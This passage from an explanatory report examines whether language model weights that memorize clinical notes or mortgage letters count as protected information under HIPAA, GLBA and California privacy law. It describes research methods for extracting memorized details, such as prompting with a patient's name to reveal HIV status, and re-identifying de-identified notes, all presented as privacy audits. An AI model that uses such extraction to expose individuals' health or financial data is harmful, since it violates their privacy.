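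The team trained the model on the notes three times and reported results only from the end. The model's error on unseen notes rose with each pass after the first while its error on the training notes kept falling, a standard sign that a model is learning its training text too closely. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less leakage. The team also tested the model before the conversational training a finished product would have. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of leak can happen, but it doesn't show how much a hospital's own model would leak.

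### Covered entities and business associates

Insurers, clearinghouses and health care providers that are subject to HIPAA are called "covered entities". A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf is a business associate, and so is a subcontractor that does the same for a business associate.

Suppose a clinic hires a software company to build a note-writing assistant from its patients' notes. The company is a business associate, and so is the cloud provider that stores the notes for it. The clinic must sign a contract with the company that limits what the company does with protected health information. A university team that obtains the notes for its own research is usually not a business associate, because it is not working on the clinic's behalf, but the clinic still needs a legal basis for giving it the notes.

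### When PHI may be used for training

HIPAA has no special rule for training a model, so training counts as a use of PHI. The clinic does not need patients' authorisation to train a model for treatment, payment or its own operations. Operations include assessing and improving the quality of care, so training an assistant for its own doctors plausibly qualifies. Studies whose main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge count as research instead. When the clinic uses PHI for operations, it must also make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum necessary, and a model that drafts notes probably does not need patients' real names.

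The software company has less freedom. It may use the notes for the clinic's purposes, within the limits of the contract, but improving a product it sells to other hospitals mainly benefits the company itself. The usual way around this is to de-identify the notes first, if the contract allows it, because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data.

For research, the clinic needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research ethics. The board may waive authorisation only if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise. The researchers also need an adequate plan to destroy the identifiers at the earliest opportunity, unless there is a good reason to keep them. Stanford's board approved Ronaghi's experiment with a waiver of consent, and the team kept all the notes in a restricted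 computing environment. Under a destruction plan, researchers can delete every note on schedule and still have a model that produces the notes when someone enters a name and a visit date, so the board also needs to ask what will happen to the model.

A patient's earlier permission may not cover training a new model. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle et al., 2026) describes a hospital whose patients agreed to medical research. Years later the hospital contributes their notes to train a commercial model, and some patients withdraw their consent. Under HIPAA an authorisation covers only the purposes it describes, so the hospital would need a new one, a waiver or de-identified notes if the original did not cover this training. Even if the original did cover it, a patient could still revoke the authorisation, but that would not undo what the hospital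 had already done in reliance on it.

### Are the weights PHI?

Health information can be PHI without naming anyone, if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify a person. PHI excludes a few categories, such as a hospital's employment records about its own staff and information about people who died more than 50 years ago. It can be in any format. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to update the rules on electronic PHI, repeats that the term covers information in electronic media "or any other form or medium".

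So weights are not excluded from the definition just because they contain no rows. HHS already takes this approach to encryption, treating a cloud company that stores encrypted PHI as a business associate even if it has no key to read it. Weights are also unreadable on their own, but anyone can run them with ordinary software. In Ronaghi's experiment, prompting the model with a name and some appointment details revealed the HIV status of about a third of the HIV patients tested.

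One argument against treating a model's weights as PHI is that they identify nobody until someone types in a name, so only the outputs can be personal information. This argument has also come up under California law. But a hospital database also returns a patient's file only when someone searches for it. A stronger argument is that a model may have memorized a great deal about some patients and nothing about others, and HIPAA has no threshold for deciding when a model as a whole contains PHI. It seems clear enough that Ronaghi's model does, since it demonstrably encodes identifiable health information about at least some patients. Whether a model that has passed careful tests contains PHI is an open question.

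The January 2025 proposal comes closest to an official answer. It discusses electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data. According to the consultancy NFP and a law firm's summary that Dissent (2025) reposted in *AI in Health Care*, this PHI is protected if a regulated entity maintains it for covered functions. Regulated entities are covered entities and business associates, and covered functions are the activities that make an organisation an insurer, a provider or a clearinghouse.

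The passage refers to PHI *in* a prediction model, so HHS evidently thinks a model can contain PHI. But HHS does not say that every model trained on PHI contains it, or how to tell whether one does. The passage also does not apply to developers who are neither covered entities nor business associates. The law firm overstates the change when it describes the proposal as establishing this protection, because HHS says existing safeguards apply to all electronic PHI "regardless of the technology used". That statement is in a part of the document that covers quantum computing and virtual reality as well as AI.

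If HHS adopts the proposal, organisations would also have to include AI tools in their written risk analysis. According to NFP, the analysis would have to consider how much PHI the tool accesses, what types of PHI it accesses, to whom it discloses the data, and who receives its output.

HHS's proposed changes to the Security Rule may not become final for a long time. In July 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that HHS had moved the final rule from its "final rule stage" to its list of long-term actions. Agencies put a rule on that list when they expect to take no action on it within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The target date slipped from May 2026 to July 2027. The new date is a planning estimate, not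 a deadline, and the current Security Rule stays in force meanwhile, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out.

### The two de-identification standards

HIPAA does not cover de-identified data, so an organisation that can show its model is de-identified does not need to settle whether the weights are PHI. There are two ways to show this.

The first, Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They include:

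- names, and addresses more specific than a state, except in many cases the first three digits of the ZIP code
- dates other than years, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs
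- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a person. The other method, Expert Determination, requires a qualified expert to find and document that the risk of identification is very small. The expert must consider who is expected to receive the information and what else they could reasonably find out.

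A model trained on identifiable notes can hardly meet Safe Harbor, because nobody can search the weights for names and delete them. Expert Determination is more promising because it requires only that the risk of identifying patients be "very small", though HIPAA sets no number for this. An expert could run Ronaghi's tests and compare the results for patients inside and outside the training data at each level of attacker knowledge. Ronaghi's model would fail, because anyone who has seen a patient's appointment reminder could exploit it. A model that showed no gap between the two groups might pass, especially if only a few hospital staff could use it. Passing would be harder for a model that anyone can download, because the expert would have to consider every possible recipient.

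If the notes met a HIPAA de-identification standard before training, the developer can use them freely, and the model would normally count as de-identified too. But suppose the hospital then tests the model and finds that it reproduces text which, combined with a patient's social media posts, identifies that patient. The hospital may now have actual knowledge that the information can identify someone, which Safe Harbor does not allow. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues consider it legally uncertain how this condition applies to leaks through a model. The rule also gives hospitals a reason not to test their models, since testing could give them that knowledge.

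Removing the 18 identifiers also leaves other sensitive details in the notes. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on hospital notes. In a sample of 200 memorized passages, the paper found 128 pieces of potentially sensitive information beyond the standard identifiers. In 32 cases, the text showed who had supplied the medical history, such as the patient's daughter. That detail is not one of the 18 identifiers, but it could help a neighbour recognise the patient.

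### Models trained on de-identified records

Two studies suggest that models trained on de-identified records leak much less. Both used MIMIC-IV, a public collection of such records from a Boston hospital. Their models learned from sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, not from written notes.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested how well the model EHRMamba2 predicted an infectious disease, a mental health condition or substance abuse from varying amounts of a patient's record. Demographics alone gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.62, which the team describes as near random. Adding the first 50 codes of the record raised them to between 0.72 and 0.75.

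Some of that rise reflects ordinary medical reasoning. One patient's record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In a more suspicious case, the prompt described a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon gone home, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The team suggests changing the patient's age to see whether the prediction stays the same. A prediction that holds for people of similar ages probably reflects a general pattern, while one that disappears after a small change may come from a single person's record.

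The team also tried to infer from the model's confidence whether a patient's record had been in the training data. Revealing this is itself a privacy risk, because being in a cancer clinic's training set suggests that a person has cancer. They found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data, even with 1,024 tokens of each record. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Ouyang in *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk* that an attack requiring a dozen of a patient's lab results poses very little risk, because someone with that much access doesn't need the model.

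In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) compared 300 patients in the training data with 300 outside it, all diagnosed with depression. They gave their model just enough of each record to single out the patient. It predicted depression in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so being in the training data made no measurable difference.

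They also trained a second model on the same records after adding a random A or B to the end of each one. Medical knowledge doesn't help to predict a random letter, so any success above chance has to come from memorization. The AUROC for predicting the letter was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, which is chance level, for the others. To check that the test worked, they deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered nearly every letter. The full model had therefore memorized something about its patients as a group, but too little to expose any one of them reliably.

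These results do not contradict Ronaghi's, because the models differed in size (Stibbe's had 49.5 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Ronaghi's) and in the type of record they were trained on. Probably the most important difference is that Ronaghi's notes contained names, and a name with a date of birth identifies exactly one patient. The fairest test would be to repeat Ronaghi's experiment on the same notes with the identifiers removed, which the team leaves for future work.

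### Re-identifying scrubbed notes

De-identified notes can also be traced back to patients without any memorization. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They scrubbed the notes with a standard de-identification tool and fine-tuned a small language model to predict six facts about each patient from the remaining text: sex, neighbourhood, the year and month of the note, whether the area was rich or poor, and whether the patient had public or private insurance. They then searched a database of all the patients for people who matched the predictions and picked one match at random.

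The attack found the right person at most 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the best rate from always guessing the most common value for each fact. The model's accuracy came from the medical and personal content that makes the notes useful. It predicted a patient's neighbourhood with an AUROC of 0.78 on scrubbed notes and 0.83 on the originals, so removing the identifiers lowered its performance only slightly. The diagnosis alone gave an AUROC of 0.59.

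The 0.34% figure assumes that the attacker has the complete patient database. Few outsiders have one, and someone inside the hospital would rarely need this attack, so the paper's estimate that such a risk would expose over 800,000 people across urban America is hard to take literally. On the other hand, the paper notes that a real attacker could narrow the matches using social media. Safe Harbor also allows a hospital to leave in two of the six facts, sex and the year of the note. Under Expert Determination, the expert has to judge whether 1 in 300 is a "very small" risk, whereas a hospital using Safe Harbor never has to estimate the risk.

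### If the weights are PHI: breaches

If weights are PHI, the hospital has to treat some of the model's mistakes as possible breaches. Under HIPAA, a use or disclosure of PHI that the rules do not permit counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the hospital has to weigh what the information was, who received it, whether that person actually saw it, and how far the hospital has since reduced the risk.

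Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues describe how a model might disclose memorized patient data in ordinary work. A hospital uses a note-writing model that a vendor fine-tuned on discharge summaries with the identifiers still in them. A doctor types "Follow up with cardiology" in one patient's chart and accepts the suggested ending, which contains another patient's name and appointment. This counts as a disclosure whether or not the model's weights are PHI, because the output is PHI. If a colleague spots the line and deletes it, HIPAA's exception for good-faith mistakes by staff may apply. If the chart goes to the first patient or to an outside clinic, the hospital probably has to notify the other patient within 60 days of discovering the error. It would have to search its original notes to find out whether that patient is real and, if so, who it is.

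The status of the weights matters most if the model is stolen. If the weights are PHI, the hospital must presume a breach and either show that the risk is low or notify the people affected; otherwise, it has lost only software. The hospital cannot tell which patients' data a thief could extract, but it should have a list of everyone in the training data. The cautious course would be to notify them all, which for Ronaghi's model would mean 26,948 letters. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also tell HHS within the same 60 days it has to notify patients. The notification rules do not apply if the thief took a properly encrypted file without the key.

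Stealing patient records directly is usually easier than extracting them from a model, and a hospital should weigh the risk of extraction accordingly. Ouyang reports that HHS recorded 747 breaches of health information affecting more than 500 people each in a 24-month period, most of them hacking or other IT incidents.

### Access and correction

A model that helps doctors choose treatments might be part of the designated record set, which patients have a right to see. But a hospital could hardly give a patient the model's weights, because they would be useless to her and might expose other patients' data.

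Under HIPAA, an organisation that holds the same PHI in several places has to produce it only once, so a copy of the original notes should be enough to answer a patient's access request, even if a model has memorized them. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that a final rule HHS published in November 2026 cuts the time limit for these requests from 30 days to 15 calendar days, with compliance due by 19 July 2027.

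Correction is harder. If a patient shows that her chart wrongly lists HIV, the hospital can add a correction to the chart or link to one. It cannot attach a correction to the model's weights, and the model may go on suggesting HIV when a doctor types her name. The hospital could warn its doctors or block the answer with an output filter, but neither would remove the error from the model.

### Returning or destroying PHI when a contract ends

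Every contract between a covered entity and a business associate must require the business associate, when the contract ends, to return or destroy all the PHI it still holds "in any form" and keep no copies, if feasible. If that is not feasible, the business associate must continue to protect the information as the contract requires, and may use or disclose it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible.

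Suppose the clinic ends its contract with the software company. The company can delete the notes, but it also has the model. If it trained the model only for this clinic, it can delete the whole model, and it would be hard to argue that doing so is infeasible. If it trained one model on notes from fifty clinics, deleting that model would take away a product that the other forty-nine still use, and methods for removing one clinic's notes from the weights are not yet reliable. In that case, the company could reasonably argue that destruction is infeasible.

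The vendor would then have to keep the safeguards in place for as long as the model exists, and the limit on further use could seriously hurt its business. It might be allowed to keep serving the other clinics, since their use of the model is what makes destruction infeasible. Selling the model to new customers, or building the next product from it, would be much harder to defend. These requirements apply only if the weights are PHI, so a clinic that wants to avoid that argument should say in the contract what happens to any model trained on its notes.

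### Developers outside health care

A developer that scrapes a patient forum or trains on consumer chats has no HIPAA duties. If a patient pastes her hospital notes into a chatbot, HIPAA doesn't restrict the developer from training on them, even though the same notes are protected health information (PHI) when the hospital holds them.

De-identified data can also fall permanently outside HIPAA. Once a hospital properly de-identifies its notes and sells them to an AI company that is not its business associate, only the contract and other laws limit what the company does with them. If the company's model later reveals a patient's diagnosis, HIPAA does not require the company to notify her. The hospital would have to notify her only if it had itself broken the rules, for example by selling notes that did not meet either de-identification standard.

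## GLBA: a bank model fine-tuned on customer records

People who fall behind on a mortgage write to their lender about divorces, lost jobs and illnesses, so their letters can be as revealing as a clinic's notes. The letters usually include the borrower's name and loan number. If the lender trains a model on them, GLBA raises much the same question as HIPAA does for a hospital, which is whether the model's weights are protected information.

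In a hypothetical example, a mortgage company that is not a bank has 60,000 letters from 20,000 current and former customers. It uses them to fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, to sort incoming mail into categories such as "hardship request" and "payoff question". Months later, a contractor who maintains the system copies the fine-tuned weights file to a personal laptop without permission.

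### What the rule protects

The FTC's Safeguards Rule (eCFR) protects "customer information", which it defines as "any record containing nonpublic personal information about a customer", "whether in paper, electronic, or other form", that a financial institution or someone acting for it handles or maintains. The rule does not define "record".

NPI includes information that a consumer provides to get a financial product, that results from a transaction, or that the institution otherwise learns about the consumer while providing the product. It also includes lists of consumers compiled using such information, so a list of names and street addresses drawn from account files is NPI even if every address is in the phone book.

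Information that does not identify a consumer is not NPI. The rule's examples are "aggregate information or blind data" without personal identifiers such as names, addresses or account numbers.

The 60,000 letters are customer information. If the company also kept letters from people whose applications it rejected, those letters would be NPI but not customer information, because a "customer" is someone who has a continuing relationship with the company, such as a loan.

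### Which side the weights file falls on

The company's best argument is the exclusion for aggregate information. Fine-tuning added up tiny adjustments from all 60,000 letters, and nobody could point to a name or loan number in the resulting file. The company made the file to sort mail, and nobody would ordinarily call it a record of a particular borrower. If everything calculated from customer data were customer information, even a chart of average loan balances would qualify, which the exclusion exists to prevent.

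The opposing argument relies on the same exclusion, which covers only information that does not identify a consumer. An average balance does not reveal any one borrower's balance, but if the model completes the opening of a letter with the right borrower's name and loan number, its weights encode information that identifies that borrower. As under HIPAA, the words "other form" are broad enough to include a weights file.

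Even the fact that someone is a customer counts as NPI. The contractor knows whose letters the company used, so a memorized name alone would reveal that this person had a mortgage there. Since the definition of customer information refers to information about "a customer", one memorized borrower could be enough to bring the whole file under it.

The second reading seems better for a model that has demonstrably memorized customers' details, and the aggregate exclusion seems right for one that has memorized none. The company therefore has to find out whether its model has memorized any, even if it trained the model only to output categories and might assume that such a model would not learn names.

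### Names the model only reads

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on documents that contained personal details, but the answers the models learned to give contained none.

One of their datasets had about 30,000 artificial financial documents, including loan applications and insurance policies, in seven languages. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion weights, to sort them into 52 categories, and its accuracy rose from 12% to 87%. They then prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each personal detail, much as Luo's team had done with 100.

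In initial runs, the fine-tuned model got 11.3% of the personal details right, compared with 10.0% for the original model. The team's fuller count shows the same pattern. It includes a version that the researchers trained further, using direct preference optimization (DPO), to prefer text with the personal details masked.

| Correct details | Original model | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
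|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,402 | 3,601 | 2,616 |
| Companies | 3,092 | 2,892 | 2,024 |
| Email addresses | 2,176 | 2,695 | 2,586 |
| Street addresses | 577 | 990 | 295 |
| Other | 342 | 295 | 145 |
| Total | 9,589 | 10,473 | 7,666 |

Most of the successes therefore had nothing to do with fine-tuning. The artificial documents repeat names like "John Doe", which a model can easily guess. After fine-tuning, the model produced slightly more correct names but fewer distinct ones (1,720 instead of 1,758). Fine-tuning had the clearest effect on street addresses, with a rise of over 70%.

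The researchers also used 26,306 real discharge letters from a Munich hospital to train models to write each patient's follow-up plan, and they masked the names in the plans. After fine-tuning, the model gave higher probabilities to the names in the letters, and the researchers conclude that it had memorized details it saw only as input.

Extraction changed much less. Given 50 tokens of a letter, the small Llama model produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it in the main run, but the count after fine-tuning averaged only 46 over five runs. The number of different names hardly changed, from 15 before fine-tuning to an average of 14 after.

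Some of the paper's larger figures count any output that matches any name in the letters. When told to "recover" the text, the original model produced 17,282 different names that appear in letters it had never seen. Those were guesses, presumably common German names, so this measure is weak evidence of memorization.

The study is fair evidence that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce names it has only read, but weak evidence that an outsider could extract many of them. The rise in probabilities may partly reflect the model learning where names appear in a discharge letter, since the study used the original model for comparison, not letters left out of training. The risk is probably greater if a lender trains its model to write letters, because Ronaghi and colleagues' model, which learned to write clinical notes, revealed far more.

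The mortgage company also cannot identify the customers most at risk by counting each customer's letters. In Szep's hospital data, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the team made each training adjustment about ten times larger. Repetition had a much larger effect in Wei and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies.

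DPO cut the number of correct financial details below the original model's, but accuracy at sorting documents fell from 87% to 79%. The team also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the weights and adds random noise. Over repeated runs on the hospital letters, it reduced the number of names extracted with the first-letter hint by about 40%, more than the other methods. But it protects single documents, so a borrower who wrote ten letters, or whose husband wrote some of them, gets less protection than its mathematical guarantee suggests.

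The company is better placed than most researchers to test its model because it has all the training letters and can compare them with letters that arrived after training.

### Safeguarding the file

If the tests show that the model has memorized customers' details, the company should treat the weights file as customer information and apply the Safeguards Rule to it. It can comply with much of the rule by handling the file like any other sensitive file.

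The company has to identify and manage its data and systems, which amounts to keeping an inventory. It can list the weights file, its backups and the letters used in training. Like the hospital, it can list everyone in the training set but can't tell whose details the weights encode. If it wants to know whom a future theft might affect, it has to keep the list of people after the letters are gone. But a list of former borrowers is also customer information and has its own disposal deadline.

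The company can only partly control access to the model. It can restrict who opens the file, require multi-factor authentication and log downloads. It can also put the model behind a program that accepts a letter and returns only a category, so that mailroom staff cannot prompt it freely. But it cannot restrict access to individual borrowers' data inside the weights, so an engineer who needs the file to fix the sorting program can prompt the model about any of them. Logging downloads also doesn't limit or record what the contractor does with a copy at home.

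The company must encrypt customer information in storage and in transit over outside networks, and it can easily encrypt a weights file. However, the file has to be decrypted to run, so encryption does little against someone authorised to run it.

The company might say that weights are unreadable and so as good as encrypted. When the FTC revised the rule in 2021, a car dealers' association asked it to accept any method that makes data "unreadable or unusable". The FTC refused because companies could then have claimed to encrypt data by aggregating it or scrambling it in a way that common programs could reverse. Encryption under the rule must meet current cryptographic standards, which model weights do not. The refusal doesn't settle what counts as customer information, but it suggests that the FTC would care whether ordinary software can recover the data.

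The company must choose service providers that can protect customer information, bind them by contract to do so and reassess them periodically. A service provider is anyone who gets access to customer information while providing services directly to the company. These duties clearly apply if the contractor handled the letters, but if the contractor handled only the weights, they apply only if the weights are customer information. The contract can forbid copying either way, but a periodic assessment is unlikely to find a copy on a private laptop. Unlike HIPAA, the rule does not require the contract to make the contractor return or destroy everything at the end.

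Disposal is the hardest duty to apply. Suppose a customer paid off her mortgage in June 2024 and the company last used her letters for her account that month. The company should dispose of the letters by June 2026 unless an exception applies. Running the model to sort other people's mail doesn't extend that deadline, because it isn't a service to her.

The company can delete her letters, but it cannot remove only her details from the model's weights. The rule makes an exception to disposal where "targeted disposal is not reasonably feasible" because of how the company maintains the information. The company could also argue that the model is necessary for its business, but it would struggle to show that her letters in particular are necessary.

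Whether the feasibility exception applies depends on how hard it is to retrain the model. Szep and colleagues needed at most 24 hours on a single graphics processor to fine-tune any of their models. A company with a similar model could drop the expired letters and fine-tune the original model again once a year. Many developers, including Szep's team, leave the downloaded weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights. If the company keeps those in a separate file, deleting that file removes everything the model learned from the letters. Disposal would then be hard to call infeasible, although the rule does not say whether "targeted disposal" includes retraining. A lender that trained a very large model from scratch would have a better claim to the exception.

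### When the contractor copies the file

The company has 30 days to notify the FTC after it discovers a "notification event", in which someone acquires unencrypted customer information without the authorisation of the person it is about. The company is considered to have discovered the event on the first day that any employee, officer or agent other than the culprit knew of it. If a systems administrator notices the download on 3 May, the deadline is 2 June, even if the managers hear about it later.

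The contractor certainly acquired an unencrypted copy of the file, but the company doesn't know how many borrowers' information it contains. Suppose the company prompts the model with the openings of its customers' letters. The model supplies the correct loan number for 310 customers, and for nobody in a comparable group whose letters were not in the training set. If only the 310 count, the company is below the reporting threshold of 500 consumers, but if everyone in the training set counts, it must report an event involving 20,000 people.

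Reporting is the safer course because failed prompts do not show that the other 19,690 borrowers' details are absent from the file, and the notice must include the number of consumers "affected or potentially affected". Under the rule, unauthorised access is presumed to mean unauthorised acquisition, but that presumption does not settle the dispute over what the file contains.

The Safeguards Rule does not require the company to tell its customers, though state breach laws may. If the weights are not customer information, the company does not have to notify the FTC either. The copying could still be a "security event", because that term includes misuse of any system that holds customer information, and the sorting system holds the incoming letters. In that case, the copying would belong in the company's annual security report to its board.

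### Opt-outs and reuse

Regulation P's opt-out applies only to sharing with outside companies, so the mortgage company may train its own model on customers' letters without offering them an opt-out. The opt-out box in the official model privacy notice in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has the heading "To limit our sharing".

Customers also cannot opt out when an institution shares their information with an outside company it hires. The institution must mention this kind of sharing in its notice, and the contract must forbid the company to use the information for anything other than the work it was hired to do. The contractor could therefore receive the letters to build the sorting model but could not use them to train its own product.

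The limits are looser for an outside company that gets NPI for its own purposes after customers had a chance to opt out. It may use the information for any purpose, including training, but may pass it on only to recipients the lender could lawfully have given it to directly. An AI company might buy the letters on these terms and publish a model trained on them. If the model has memorized borrowers' details, publishing it arguably discloses them to everyone who downloads it, which the lender's notice probably wouldn't have covered. If the weights are not NPI, the restriction applies only to the letters, and the AI company can distribute the model freely.

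A customer may opt out at any time, but this only stops future sharing. If she opts out after the sale, the lender must stop sharing her letters, but the buyer's model stays as it is.

### Banks and Congress

Banks follow security standards set by their own supervisors instead of the FTC's, but both sets of standards define customer information in almost the same way. Four agencies write the privacy regulations, and most financial regulators have some power to enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026). A bank and a mortgage company with identical models could therefore get different answers from their regulators about whether the model weights count as customer information.

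As of late 2026, no regulator or court appears to have said whether a model's weights can be customer information under GLBA. The FTC has made companies delete models, but in cases under other laws.

Congress has not addressed the question either. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026), would require financial institutions to describe in their privacy notices, by category, how they use artificial intelligence to collect, process and use NPI, but it does not mention model weights or training. Under the bill, the mortgage company would probably have to disclose that it uses AI on customers' letters, but perhaps not that it trained a model on them.

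GLBA gives customers no right to have their information deleted. The bill would give that right only to former customers, who could ask an institution to delete "any nonpublic personal information" it holds about them. The institution would have 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GLBA Modernization Legislation* (2026) describes this right as narrower than those in some state privacy laws.

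For a model, though, the proposed right could be stricter than the current disposal rule. The bill has exceptions for information that an institution must keep by law or for certain continuing purposes, such as those connected with a credit dispute, but none for information that is impractical to delete. If the weights contain a former borrower's NPI and she asks for its deletion, the mortgage company could not refuse on the ground that removing her data alone is infeasible. It would have to retrain the model or argue that the weights contain nothing about her.

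The bill was still under consideration in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, joined dozens of other organisations in opposing a draft. They objected that it would extend a system that relies on consumers to protect their own privacy, and that it gave consumers no right to sue. MeriTalk reports that a companion bill for the wider economy does not mention AI.

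The GUARD bill would also override state laws that set privacy or security requirements for financial institutions. States can currently set stricter rules than GLBA does, though many of their general privacy laws exempt financial institutions or the data that GLBA covers.

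## California's definition of personal information and the FTC's orders to delete models

Hospitals and lenders have to judge for themselves whether a model's weights are protected information, because no US regulator has told them. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout (2026) argues that weights are never protected information and that privacy law should deal only with what a model outputs. The center is a US think tank that often opposes new regulation of technology companies. By contrast, California's legislature added AI systems to its definition of personal information in 2024. The FTC has made several companies delete models without deciding what the models contained.

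### The case for regulating only outputs

Stout argues that model weights alone would not break privacy law, because models rarely memorize personal information and US privacy statutes bind only certain organisations and impose liability for disclosing or misusing information. Stout also argues that rules treating models like databases would discourage useful technology while preventing little harm. Stout considers only the finished model, not whether developers may lawfully train on personal data.

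The evidence that memorization is rare includes developers' tests in which recent models, given a snippet of training text, continued it verbatim about 1–4% of the time. Stout also cites the 0.1% figure for GPT-2, which was calculated by counting hundreds of thousands of unchecked texts as free of memorized material. Because models are more likely to memorize repeated text, Stout expects academics, journalists and public figures to be most at risk, since their details appear all over the web.

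This is mostly right for models trained on the open web. It is less reliable for models that hospitals and lenders train on their own files, as Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment with clinical notes showed.

Stout defines memorized text as training text that a model reproduces in its outputs. This definition also assumes that weights cannot hold memorized information nobody has extracted, which is the point in dispute. Llama 3.1 70B encodes far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could realistically extract, and Stout has no term for the rest. Stout also classes phone numbers as highly predictable text, though only their format is predictable.

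Neither HIPAA nor GLBA exempts organisations that hold only a little protected information. The rarity of memorization is a good reason not to presume that every model contains personal information, but any particular model may still contain some.

Stout's argument about who has duties is stronger. Stout goes through five federal statutes, including HIPAA, GLBA and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and shows that none of them covers a developer merely because its web-scraped training data mention someone's illness or mortgage. A hospital or lender that fine-tunes a model on its own records, though, already has duties under HIPAA or GLBA. Stout accepts that these two laws apply when such organisations use a model, but says little about weights that encode their patients' or customers' details.

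Security duties apply before anything leaks, so the claim that liability begins with disclosure fits them badly, though it does fit lawsuits over published secrets. The mortgage company might have had to notify the FTC when its contractor copied the weights, even though the model had not yet produced any output. Stout lists "failure to safeguard" among the grounds for liability but doesn't take it into account in the conclusion about weights.

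Stout also warns that an agency would probably face a legal challenge if it declared weights to be personal information. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so HHS or the FTC would have to persuade a court that the existing definitions cover weights. This is a serious obstacle for a federal agency, but a legislature can change the definition.

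### What California's legislature wrote

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which voters expanded in 2020, gives state residents rights over personal information that larger for-profit businesses hold. The act defines personal information as information that identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked with a particular consumer or household. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) added a list of formats in which such information can exist. The list includes paper documents, vinyl records and "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

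The draft of June 2024 had instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Industry groups objected that nobody can link weights to an individual and that businesses could not fulfill access or deletion requests for them. The bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that generative models can reproduce their training data and work much like .zip files. She argued that a company could compress personal information with a language model and send it to a buyer, and that the law should treat this like sending a compressed spreadsheet. She agreed to the new wording to make the clause clearer.

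The change did not satisfy the opponents. In *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), a letter on behalf of several industry associations, the California Chamber of Commerce asked the governor to veto the bill. "Model weights are just numbers", the Chamber argued, and the new clause might still extend the law to them. It also objected that the research paper behind the .zip comparison showed that trained models can compress other material, not that every model is a compressed copy of its training data.

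The Chamber's claim that weights contain no personal information is too strong. Memorized text is in the weights themselves, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues showed when they recovered most of a novel from models they had given only its opening. The Chamber is right about the paper, though, because in Bauer-Kahan's example the personal information would be in the compressed file and the model would only be the tool for unpacking it.

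Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that the bill leaves "systems" undefined. A system may include the user interface and the output filter as well as the model. Suppose a model has memorized a woman's private phone number, but a filter blocks it every time. The developer could argue that its system cannot output the number and therefore does not contain it. If a thief then copies the weights without the filter, the number becomes available again. The June draft would have covered the weights with or without a filter.

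The clause is also broad in places, because a chatbot can output personal information without having memorized it. The user may have just typed the information, or the chatbot may have found it through a web search or guessed it correctly. However, the legislature wrote only that personal information "can exist" in a system capable of outputting it. The information must also meet the main definition, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether the system itself holds it.

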